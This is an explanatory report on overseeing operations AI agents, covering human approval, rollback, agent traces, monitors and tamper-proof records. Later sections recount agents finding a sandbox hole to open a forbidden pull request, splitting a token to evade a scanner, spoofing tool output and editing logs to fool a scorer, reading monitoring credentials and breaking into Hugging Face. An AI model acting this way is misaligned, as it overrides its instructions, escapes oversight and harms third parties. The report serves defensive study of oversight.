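| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the uncertainty range runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

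For changes to live systems, Bilal and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer the exact edit, its preconditions, the checks it has passed, the canary release plan, the rollback triggers, and links to the evidence. The shop's engineer also needs a forecast. At 03:10, an engineer could easily approve the prompt "Raise the checkout's memory limit to 1,024 MiB?", but would be more likely to object if it added that memory has grown by 100 MiB an hour since the 18:07 release and that the checkout will crash again at about 11:15 even with the new limit.

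### Do people check what they approve?

Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, but they had little at stake. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real projects. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% over the reviewers' whole experience.

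Reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have improved. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The fall in comments suggests that reviewers checked less carefully, but better code would also need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't separate the two explanations.

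People can also approve a change without being convinced by it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another way. Rejecting a change should therefore also stop the agent from trying to achieve the same effect in other ways.

Human approval is a useful check on an agent's actions, but it is too unreliable to be the final safeguard. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with enough information rejected about three-quarters of the unsafe actions. Budichenko therefore goes too far in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a talk for engineers, by concluding that approval "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions.

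### Fewer approvals, or better ones?

Grouping related actions into a single decision can reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that do this, and others that ask only when an action would leave an isolated environment.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have noticed a danger. Grouping steps for approval could also hide one harmful step among ten routine ones. A group that contains only restarts of one service is easier to judge than one that mixes different kinds of steps.

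Risk tiers let low-risk changes through automatically so reviewers can focus on the rest. A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some, if reviewers tire as requests accumulate. The benefit depends on putting actions in the right tier. In one simulated policy from *Approve What, Exactly?*, the system asked people only about amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time, mostly through effects that the policy allowed without asking.

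Letting users write an agent's permission rules may protect them less than having them review each action. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed actions one at a time. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 16 people in the initial sample wrote rules. The people who reviewed each action still approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

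*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers by putting known-bad changes into the approval queue and recording how many of the changes they catch. For the shop, a fake request to set the memory limit to 100 MiB would be a good test, as long as approving it does nothing. The paper also recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer and having the system slow or pause agents when the queue exceeds it.

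Even with its automated check running, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Staged rollout

A canary release works for settings as well as code. The shop runs three copies of the checkout, so it could change the memory limit on one copy first. With the 100 MiB slip, that copy would fail to start while the other two kept serving customers.

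The limit of 1,024 MiB would do very well in the same test. The two unchanged copies would crash every three hours, and the changed one about every eight. Anyone comparing them after four hours would apply the new limit everywhere.

A canary release might have missed the original leak too. Suppose the new version first received 5% of the traffic, while a normal copy receives a third. If the leak grows with the number of discount lookups, memory would rise by only 15 MiB an hour, and the new version would first crash after 20 hours. Comparing memory growth per request would reveal the problem much sooner than waiting for errors.

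Some changes can't be rolled out gradually. A new firewall rule or a renamed database column usually affects everyone at once, so these changes depend more on the earlier checks.

### Automatic rollback

After a change takes effect, a program can monitor the telemetry for a set time and restore the old version if the service gets worse. The monitoring must last longer than the effect takes to appear in the telemetry, and the old version must still exist. In the AWS outage, a clean-up program had deleted the plan that the system was using.

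*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that uses many of these protections when its agents repair a major cloud provider's network. Before a repair, the system saves the device's configuration and checks whether other equipment can take over the device's work and whether other repairs are under way nearby. It blocks any action whose estimated blast radius is too large and refers the action to a person. After a repair, it monitors the device and rolls back the change if the device's health declines. If repairs for one kind of incident fail too often, the agents get less freedom to handle that kind.

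Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood incidents by itself, makes unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, and has had "zero critical incidents". But he doesn't say how many repairs it has made or what counts as critical. The design is useful, but outsiders can't tell how safe it is without those details, because zero critical incidents would be much weaker evidence after 300 repairs than after 300,000.

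Developers surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted people to control all changes to production and ruled out autonomous rollbacks. Their concern makes sense when an agent chooses which release to remove, because that release may contain a security fix. The risk is smaller when a fixed rule reverses a change that the agent made five minutes ago.

### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback brings back the earlier version but doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime.

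If an agent deletes a shop's customer orders, restoring the old code doesn't bring them back. The shop needs a separate backup, and a backup from midnight won't contain the orders placed since. If an agent emails 4,000 customers that their payments failed, the shop can send a correction, but some customers will already have paid again. If an agent leaks a customer's home address, the shop can't make it private again. If it posts a secret key in public, the shop can cancel the key but can't recover data that someone has already taken with it.

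He and Yu acknowledge that their system can't undo a completed action and can only compensate for it, for example by refunding a duplicate payment.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. Railway now waits 48 hours before erasing a volume, and the shop could hold an agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A delay can't recover a secret that has already left the company, so the agent also needs strict limits on where it can send data.

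In the illustrative example, a rollback lowered the accuracy the agent needed from 89% to 57%. An action that nobody can undo can require far higher accuracy. If a wrong deletion lost the equivalent of 10,000 minutes and a correct one saved 30, the agent would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time.

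## What must be recorded to see what an agent did and why?

To undo an agent's change or prevent the next bad one, a team first has to find out what the agent did. They can start with the log of the system it changed, which usually records the time, account and target of each change. That is often enough when the account belongs to one person, because a colleague can ask that person about the change.

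A request log is rarely enough to explain an agent's actions. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway received a valid token and a valid request to delete a volume. A log of that request could show which token the caller used, but not that the caller was an agent, that its task was in staging, or that it had found the token in an unrelated file after a credential error. An engineer needs the agent trace to learn those details.

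### The fields of an agent trace

A useful agent trace contains the following:

- The task and who requested it. If the shop's agent mutes an alert, an engineer needs to know whether someone told it to clear the alert or to fix the checkout. The first is a bad instruction and the second is a bad decision.
- The agent's identity, including its version and session. Two sessions of one agent may work on the same incident, and perhaps only one of them made the change.
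- The model and prompt version. Someone may edit the prompt on Tuesday, and the model may change on Thursday. If nobody records this, an engineer who tests the agent on Friday is testing a different agent.
- The data it read. An agent that follows planted text or an outdated document appears to have made a strange choice until someone sees the text.
- Every tool call, with its arguments and result. Without the address, the Prisma command that emptied a developer's database would look like a routine comparison. At Replit, the exact queries would help show why they returned nothing before the agent deleted data.
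- The rules in force at the time. If the shop later raises its limit for automatic merges, the new rule won't explain an old merge.
- Approvals, including what the approver saw. A record like this would settle whether anyone approved the deletion attributed to Kiro.
- The resulting change and its later effect. Raising the checkout's memory limit looked like a success for eight hours.

An opinion piece on the blog of CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and OpenTelemetry, proposes a similar list and adds the explanations that the agent considered and rejected. The addition is sensible because agents in benchmarks often settle on the first plausible anomaly, and a trace without any rejected explanations would be a warning sign that this had happened.

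### Joining the agent trace to other records

An agent's trace can be misleading on its own. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running agents, describes an agent that created 43 duplicate tickets overnight, though it doesn't say where this happened. The first request succeeded, but the reply timed out, so the agent kept trying. Red Hat argues that a trace would have exposed the loop within minutes, but the agent's side of the record might show only timeouts, which look like an ordinary failure. The ticket system's records would show that the requests had worked, so an engineer needs both sets of records and a way to match them.

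A shared identifier links the agent's trace to the records of the systems it calls. A team can record the trace as spans, the same format it uses to follow a customer's request through its services. When a session starts, the software running the agent creates a trace ID and puts it on every span. If the agent calls a tool on another machine, the software sends the trace ID with the request in a field named `traceparent`. The other machine puts the same ID on its own spans, so one search finds the records from both machines. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes how to include this field in the protocol's requests.

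In an example from *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from the Kubernetes project Kube Agentic Networking, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, and a gateway between the agent and the tool refuses. The spans for the model call, the tool request, the gateway and the permission check share a trace ID. A final span shows that no rule had allowed the deletion, so the gateway refused it by default. The proposal also calls for sending the IDs of the agent and of the user who delegated the task along the same path.

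A pull request can break this chain, because a commit doesn't include a trace ID unless someone adds one, and the merge may happen hours later. The commit's own ID can link the records instead. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for CI/CD spans* set out how to describe a pipeline run, and under related conventions the record can include an ID for the run and the commit it used. An investigator can then follow the agent trace to the commit, the pipeline run, and telemetry from the new version.

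Some teams combine a pull request's commits into one new commit when they merge it, and the new commit has a different ID. If the shop does this, it would have to record both IDs, or the agent trace would lead to a commit that the pipeline never deployed.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves optional

OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming the fields in an AI agent's spans, so that one company's tools can read another's records, but these conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page is now only a notice that they have moved to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June. On 21 August, the repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. The conventions for pipeline runs are further along, at the release candidate stage.

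The table shows how the version before the move treated the most important fields, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. "Opt-in" means software should leave the field out unless a user turns it on.

| What an engineer needs | Field | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent ran | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | When available |
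| Which session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | When available |
| Which model | `gen_ai.request.model` | When available |
| Which tool it called | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Its instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
| What the model received | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| The details of a tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |

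With the default settings, an engineer could see that the shop's agent used its configuration tool at 03:09, but not what the agent changed or what it had read beforehand. That information is enough to find a slow or expensive step, but not to explain a decision.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions suit a developer looking for a bug better than an auditor. They have no field for who delegated the task, whether a policy permitted a tool call, or whether a person approved it. Each approval must also refer to a specific action, or nobody can tell whether the agent did what the person agreed to. Kube Agentic Networking would add fields for the decision to allow or deny a request and the rule behind it. Its examples cover automatic checks, so a team would still need its own field for a person's approval.

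Adopting the conventions doesn't ensure that every action appears in the trace, either. Wang points out that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If the shop recorded its agent only at a gateway, a command the agent ran on its own machine would leave no span.

### From an alert to a bad change

Suppose the shop still merges its agent's small configuration changes automatically, and the agent is connected to GitHub through the account of an engineer called Dana. The checkout has its memory leak. At noon a customer complains about a lost order, and a colleague of Dana's finds these records:

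| Time | Record | Contents | Joined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:07 | Alert | Three checkout crashes in eight hours | Trace `7c1e` |
| 03:07 | Agent session | Agent `checkout-ops`, prompt version 31, task: "Resolve this alert" | Trace `7c1e` |
| 03:08 | Tool call, read playbook | Result: "If the checkout runs out of memory, double its limit" | Trace `7c1e` |
| 03:09 | Tool call, open pull request | Memory limit from 512 to 1,024 MiB, GitHub author Dana | Trace `7c1e`, commit `b52f` |
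| 03:10 | Deployment | Merged by rule `small-config`, no reviewer, pipeline run 9931 | Commit `b52f` |
| 11:17 | Checkout crash | Out of memory at 1,024 MiB | Commit `b52f` |

The colleague can now follow the whole sequence. The agent opened a playbook that recommended doubling the limit, then proposed doing so. The rule merged the change without a reviewer, and the checkout crashed again eight hours later. The team can correct the playbook and stop the rule from merging the agent's changes.

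Each row below removes one field and leaves the others in place.

| Missing field | Question the colleague can't answer |
|---|---|
| Task | Did the team ask for a repair, or only for the alert to be resolved? |
| Agent identity | Which agent made the change, and does it need different permissions? |
| Prompt version | Would the agent running today have the same instructions? |
| Playbook text | What advice did the agent have when it chose a higher limit over a rollback? |
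| Merge rule | Why did nobody review the change? |
| Trace ID | If two sessions were running at 03:09, which one opened the pull request? |
| Commit ID on the crash | Which version of the configuration was running when the checkout crashed? |

Losing the playbook text matters more than losing the arguments of the pull request call, because the text is harder to replace. Without the arguments, the colleague could still find the new limit in the repository. But if someone had edited the playbook at 09:00, the colleague would look it up by name and find advice the agent never saw. The OpenTelemetry conventions leave out tool results, including this text, by default.

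### The wrong name on a pull request

Dana was asleep at 03:09, but anyone looking only at the shop's repository would conclude that she changed the memory limit then. LaunchDarkly's repositories can also make an agent's work look like a person's. Salem explains that a person had to authorise the agents' connection to GitHub, so the agents' pull requests appear under that person's name.

GitHub correctly shows whose authorisation the agent used, but it is a mistake to assume that this person wrote the change. A complete record would separately name whoever requested the task, the agent that did it, and the person whose account it used.

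If the agent's changes were attributed to Dana, a count of her mistakes would include the agent's, and a comparison of agents with engineers would count some of the agent's failures as the engineers'. Dana could also break the checkout by hand and blame the agent, and no one could disprove it from the repository alone.

At LaunchDarkly, each pull request also links to the Jira ticket behind it, so an engineer can trace the change back to the alert despite the misleading name. Whenever an agent rejects a ticket or passes it to a person, it leaves a comment with the reason.

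The cleanest solution is to give the agent its own account. Until it has one, the shop could add the agent's name and trace ID to every pull request. The software around the model should add them, because the model would sometimes leave them out.

### Why stated reasoning isn't proof

Many agents write down their reasoning as they work. A tracing tool can store only the text it receives, and Wang notes that spans don't expose a model's private reasoning. Red Hat is less careful, saying that a tracing tool it promotes records each step, including the model's "internal reasoning".

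The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping, and it is better evidence than an apology written afterwards. If the shop's agent wrote "The playbook recommends doubling the limit" before it opened the pull request, the colleague would know to check the playbook. The reasoning might also reveal a false belief, such as that a production database was a test copy.

An agent's stated reason doesn't prove what caused its action, because a model can write a plausible reason that made little difference to its choice. For example, an agent might cite a playbook when it raises the memory limit of a container that ran out of memory. Raising the limit is common advice for that problem, so the agent might have done it without the playbook and cited the playbook because it was there.

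The team could test this by using the saved data to rerun the session 20 times with the playbook's advice and 20 times without it. If the agent raises the limit in 18 runs with the advice and 17 without, the playbook made little difference, regardless of what the agent wrote. If the agent raises the limit in only 3 of the runs without the advice, the playbook is a likely cause.

Such a test needs the original model, the prompt and the full result of each tool call. The software should return the saved results instead of querying live systems, and block any attempt to change production. If the provider has withdrawn the model, a newer one may respond differently, which would make the test weak evidence about the original decision.

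### How well can failures be located?

Even a complete trace may be hard to use. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that an early decision may cause a failure that appears dozens or hundreds of steps later. Reading the whole trace by hand takes a lot of work, and two readers may disagree about which step caused the failure.

Researchers therefore test whether programs can find the earliest step whose error caused a failure. They collect transcripts of failed tasks and label that step in each one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two measures. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which the program picks the labelled step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks any step by the agent that took the labelled step. With only one agent, as at the shop, agent accuracy would be 100%,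 so the team would learn nothing from it.

Step accuracy has been low:

- *AgenTracer* (2025) reports 31.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 29.5% for GPT-4.1 on the automatically generated part of a benchmark called Who&When. The models had the correct answer to the failed task to help them.
- In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 found the step in only 2.0% to 3.6% of cases when they read the whole transcript at once. A method called AgentScope, which breaks the analysis into structured parts, raised this to between 28.4% and 31.4%.
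- The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

These results come from different tests, so they don't show a steady improvement from 2025 to 2026. The lowest figures are about what random guessing would achieve on transcripts of 28 to 50 steps. Giving a long trace to a model and asking what went wrong is therefore a poor way to investigate an incident, at least with those two models.

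The *Cascade* result depended partly on removing irrelevant details before the analysis while keeping track of which call led to which. This filtering raised step accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over the same method without it. A team can't know in advance which details will be irrelevant, so it should still record the full trace, and it can filter a copy for analysis.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also uses a measure that accepts a prediction within a fixed distance of the labelled step. This may be the more useful measure for a team, because an engineer can easily read a few steps on either side, so a prediction that is slightly off may still save time.

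Exact agreement with a label may also be too strict a standard when several steps contributed to a failure. Under the researchers' definition, the mistake at the shop would probably be the agent's decision to raise the limit, or its failure to look further after reading the playbook. The team would also want to know about the playbook and the merge rule, which aren't mistakes by the agent.

These programs get only the transcript, whereas operations teams have deployment records and telemetry that show when each change took effect and when the service got worse. An engineer can therefore start from the harmful change and work backwards. These studies don't measure how much that helps.

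### Volume and sampling

OpenTelemetry gives storage cost as one reason to leave out prompts and outputs by default. The cost depends heavily on how a team stores them. The software usually sends the model the whole history of a session at every call, and the conventions' field for the model's input holds that history. If each of $n$ calls adds $s$ kilobytes to the history, saving the full input every time takes

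$$s\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{s\,n\,(n+1)}{2}$$

kilobytes. With 100 calls and 4 kilobytes added by each, that is about 20 megabytes. Storing each piece of text once takes 0.4 megabytes.

At 250 investigations a month, which is typical for the Kiro team, the wasteful method would use about 5 gigabytes and the other about 100 megabytes. Both are small amounts for a company that already stores its servers' logs, so cost is a weak reason for an operations agent to discard this text. Storage would be a more serious expense for an assistant with a million sessions of the same length each month, which would need 20 terabytes a month with the wasteful method. Even when the total is small, single entries can exceed the size that a telemetry store accepts.

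Teams often reduce volume by keeping a random sample of traces. This works well enough for measuring typical response times, but works poorly for keeping evidence of rare mistakes. If the shop keeps 10% of its agent traces, it has a 90% chance of losing the trace behind a particular bad change. If the agent's software and a tool's server each choose 10% independently, they keep both halves of a session only 1% of the time. Basing the choice on the trace ID avoids this second problem, because both programs can then keep the same sessions.

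With a few hundred sessions a month, it is simpler to keep them all than to choose among them. A better rule for choosing is to wait until a session ends and keep it if the agent changed something, but that would miss sessions in which the agent only gave bad advice, as in the Amazon incident with the outdated wiki.

### Secrets and personal data

Privacy is the stronger argument against recording everything. The agent at PocketOS read a file that contained a powerful token, so a full trace of its session would contain a copy of the token. The shop's agent reads logs with customers' names and addresses, and its traces would contain those too. If more people can open the traces than the original files, recording the agent weakens the shop's security.

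OpenTelemetry describes three options, which are to leave content out, record it directly on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. The project considers recording content on the spans suitable for settings such as test environments, where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules. It recommends storing content elsewhere for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

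Storing the text separately would suit the shop. Everyone on call could see that the agent read a playbook at 03:08 and changed the memory limit at 03:09, but only a few people could open the text it read. The shop could also delete the text after a few months and keep the rest of the trace. It could then no longer explain older decisions, so it should keep the text for longer than mistakes usually take to surface, which can be weeks when the agent has saved a false lesson in memory.

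A program can also replace secrets with labels before saving the trace. If the same secret always gets the same label, an engineer can see that the agent found a secret in one file and used it in a later request, without seeing the secret. Kube Agentic Networking suggests a similar substitute for prompts, identifying each by a hash, a short code computed from its text. The team can use the hash to confirm that the agent used a prompt they still have, but not to recover a prompt that nobody saved.

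No filter finds every secret. A filter that looks for the usual format of a cloud key will miss a password that someone typed into a ticket, so the team still has to limit who can read the traces. The filter should also run before the trace leaves the agent's machine. If it runs only in the trace store, the secret has already reached another system.

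## Who watches the agent, and can it interfere with the watching?

A team can use an agent's trace to explain a bad change afterwards, but to stop one in progress it needs a monitor, a program that checks what the agent does while it works. Operations agents often have access to the logs, alerts and dashboards that a monitor relies on, so an agent may be able to change the evidence about itself.

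### Rules, baselines and a second model

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules to one action at a time. The shop might block any command that deletes a table and flag any change outside the checkout service. These rules run in milliseconds, give the same answer every time and can stop an action before it takes effect. But they cover only what their author anticipated, and few authors would have anticipated the Prisma comparison that emptied a developer's database.

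A monitor can also measure how far a session departs from the agent's usual behaviour. If the shop's agent normally makes about 40 tool calls and touches one service, a session with 400 calls across six services should raise an alarm, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Major outages also lead to unusual sessions, so false alarms tend to come when engineers are busiest. And if an agent does something harmful every night, the monitor will miss it because it is part of the agent's usual behaviour.

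The most flexible monitor is a second language model that reads the task and everything the agent has done so far, then judges where the work is heading. It can compare step 60 with an instruction from step 2. It is also slower and more expensive. It may read the same telemetry as the agent, so text that an attacker planted in a log could mislead both. If it also reads the agent's written reasoning, it can detect a plan before the agent acts on it, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this ability may be fragile.

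### When single steps look acceptable

A fixed rule can stop an agent from deleting a production database, and a simple counter can stop it from restarting the checkout service for the fifth time in an hour. A monitor needs the whole sequence of steps to catch an agent whose steps are each acceptable but together lead to something the user wouldn't allow.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes two such cases from internal use of a model built to work for long periods. In one, the model had been told to post its benchmark results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to open a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Opening a pull request is normally routine, so a monitor would have needed the Slack-only instruction to recognise this one as a violation.

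In the other case, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from an evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never found a complete token. A monitor that read both attempts together would have had an obvious reason to stop the session.

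OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity.

One of those misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out, and it could have caused an outage on a production server. OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate or a false alarm rate, and a replayed session doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, so the test shows that the safeguards improved but not by how much.

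### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. A monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

$$0.8 \times 5 = 4 \qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}995 \approx 100 \qquad \frac{4}{4 + 100} \approx 3.8\%$$

The monitor raises about 104 alarms a day. Four of them are real, and it misses a fifth harmful action. An engineer who spends five minutes on each alarm needs about 8 hours and 40 minutes a day to check them all.

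| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Catches every harmful action | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |

Reducing false flags cuts the engineer's workload far more than catching the last harmful action does, though the shop's customers might care more about catching that action.

If the monitor blocks everything it flags, it stops 4 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones each day. Blocking a log query by mistake does little harm, but blocking a rollback could prolong an outage. Automatic blocking therefore suits actions that are dangerous and rarely necessary, such as deleting a storage volume. A session should also end after several blocks, because the agent may look for a way around them, as OpenAI's model did with the scanner.

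If every flag pauses the session, longer sessions are more likely to be interrupted needlessly. When each of the 50 actions in a harmless session has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance that the agent has to stop and wait for a person at least once is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less often.

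Reviewing alarms after the action avoids the wait, but the harm may already be done. Reviewers may also dismiss a real alarm after dozens of false ones. If the shop's reviewers recognised half of the real alarms, they would catch two of the five harmful actions.

A slower, more capable model could check the alarms first. If it kept 90% of the real ones and dismissed 95% of the false ones, reviewers would get about nine alarms a day, three or four of them real. This assumes the two monitors make different mistakes.

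### When an agent can edit the evidence

Suppose the shop asks its agent to reduce the cost of storing logs. The agent turns off routine messages, including the ones that record its own restarts, so the weekly count of restarts falls to zero. The agent might also mute a system alert or edit the dashboard that tracks its success rate.

This is a conflict of interest even if the agent does not intend to hide anything. If a team uses these figures to decide how much freedom an agent gets, as in Malik's network repair system, an agent that hid its failed repairs could keep freedom it should have lost.

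Agents have also tampered with records on purpose. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

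The agents had found ways to cheat on the test, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Some broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that runs tool calls. A transcript could then show one command while the agent ran another. In one trial of the method, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

METR found false results like this in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These were small, obvious trials, but METR can't rule out others that were better hidden. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts this way, so the false results couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

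OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That appears to contradict METR. Both could be right if the agent made the tool return false output and the logging software recorded that output accurately. Protecting the logs from later edits would not have prevented that.

Some agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own containers, although they had worked out that these weren't the authoritative copies. METR had access to transcripts stored elsewhere, so these changes didn't hide the agents' actions from it.

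### Putting the records out of reach

The program that records an agent should run outside the agent's machine, under an account the agent can't use. Records from the systems the agent calls can also expose a false entry in the transcript. For example, the transcript might show a command that prints a word, while the network log shows an upload at the same moment.

Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses to change or delete old ones for a set period. A team can make edits detectable by linking the records with hashes:

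$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $h_i$ is its hash, and $H$ is the function that computes it. Changing record 12 changes its hash and every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole store could recompute all the hashes, so the team should regularly copy the newest hash to another system. The shop should still keep sensitive text in a separate store that allows deletion, and put only a hash of it in the permanent record.

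The people who administer these records should be separate from those who run the agent, and the agent's credentials should give it no route, direct or indirect, to the administrators' powers. If the shop keeps its alert rules in the same repository as the checkout's settings, an agent could edit the rules that monitor it, and the shop's automatic merge rule could deploy the edit. The monitor's credentials should also be stored separately. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets from a shared store, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

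When records stop arriving, the agent could be idle or the recorder could have failed. To distinguish the two, the recorder should also send a short signal every minute, and a program elsewhere should alert an engineer after three missed signals. Numbering the records reveals smaller gaps, such as a jump from record 42 to record 45. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had reset.

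The team must decide in advance what the agent may do during such a gap. Blocking all its changes is safest, but that could also prevent the agent from repairing the logging system. The shop could let the agent keep reading and have an engineer make any changes until the records resume.

### What did OpenAI notice, and when?

The Hugging Face incident is an unusually well-documented case of alarms about misbehaving agents. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and were not operations agents. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure their hacking ability. Many of the agents used a shared store of software packages to post messages to each other and to reach the internet. This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report.

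| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The significance was still not apparent to the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open network services | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
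| 5 July | An alert led staff to signs of an administrator-level break-in at the package store, which had crashed | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
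| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of them |

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came six days after the attack ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

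The monitoring raised alarms before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, which fits the timeline. On 27 June, staff knew which test had caused the alert and how the agents were communicating, but they let the test run.

A port sweep or a forged administrator credential is suspicious without any context, so the Cloud Security Alliance overstates the case when it argues that the breach "only exists in the sequence" of tool calls. But reading sequences would have helped show how the agents were working together. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for others to use, so a monitor that read one session at a time could have missed the connection.

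OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but hadn't run them on these tests. It claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, which didn't happen in June.

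OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If only 4 in 104 severe alerts were real, staff could pause a lot of harmless work under this rule, so it depends on keeping severe alerts accurate.

### How complete were the records?

METR had the transcripts and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so METR worked out approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. It estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

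OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages, but it can't rule this out because it had no transcripts from those last days.

METR had far too much text for people to read, so it used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse most of it. These agents made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time. One of them described how an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR can't rule out that the model deliberately misled it, though METR found no specific case of this.

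METR's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and safeguards, so the dates on which OpenAI noticed each warning come from the company's own account. Several of these dates are embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the company invented them.

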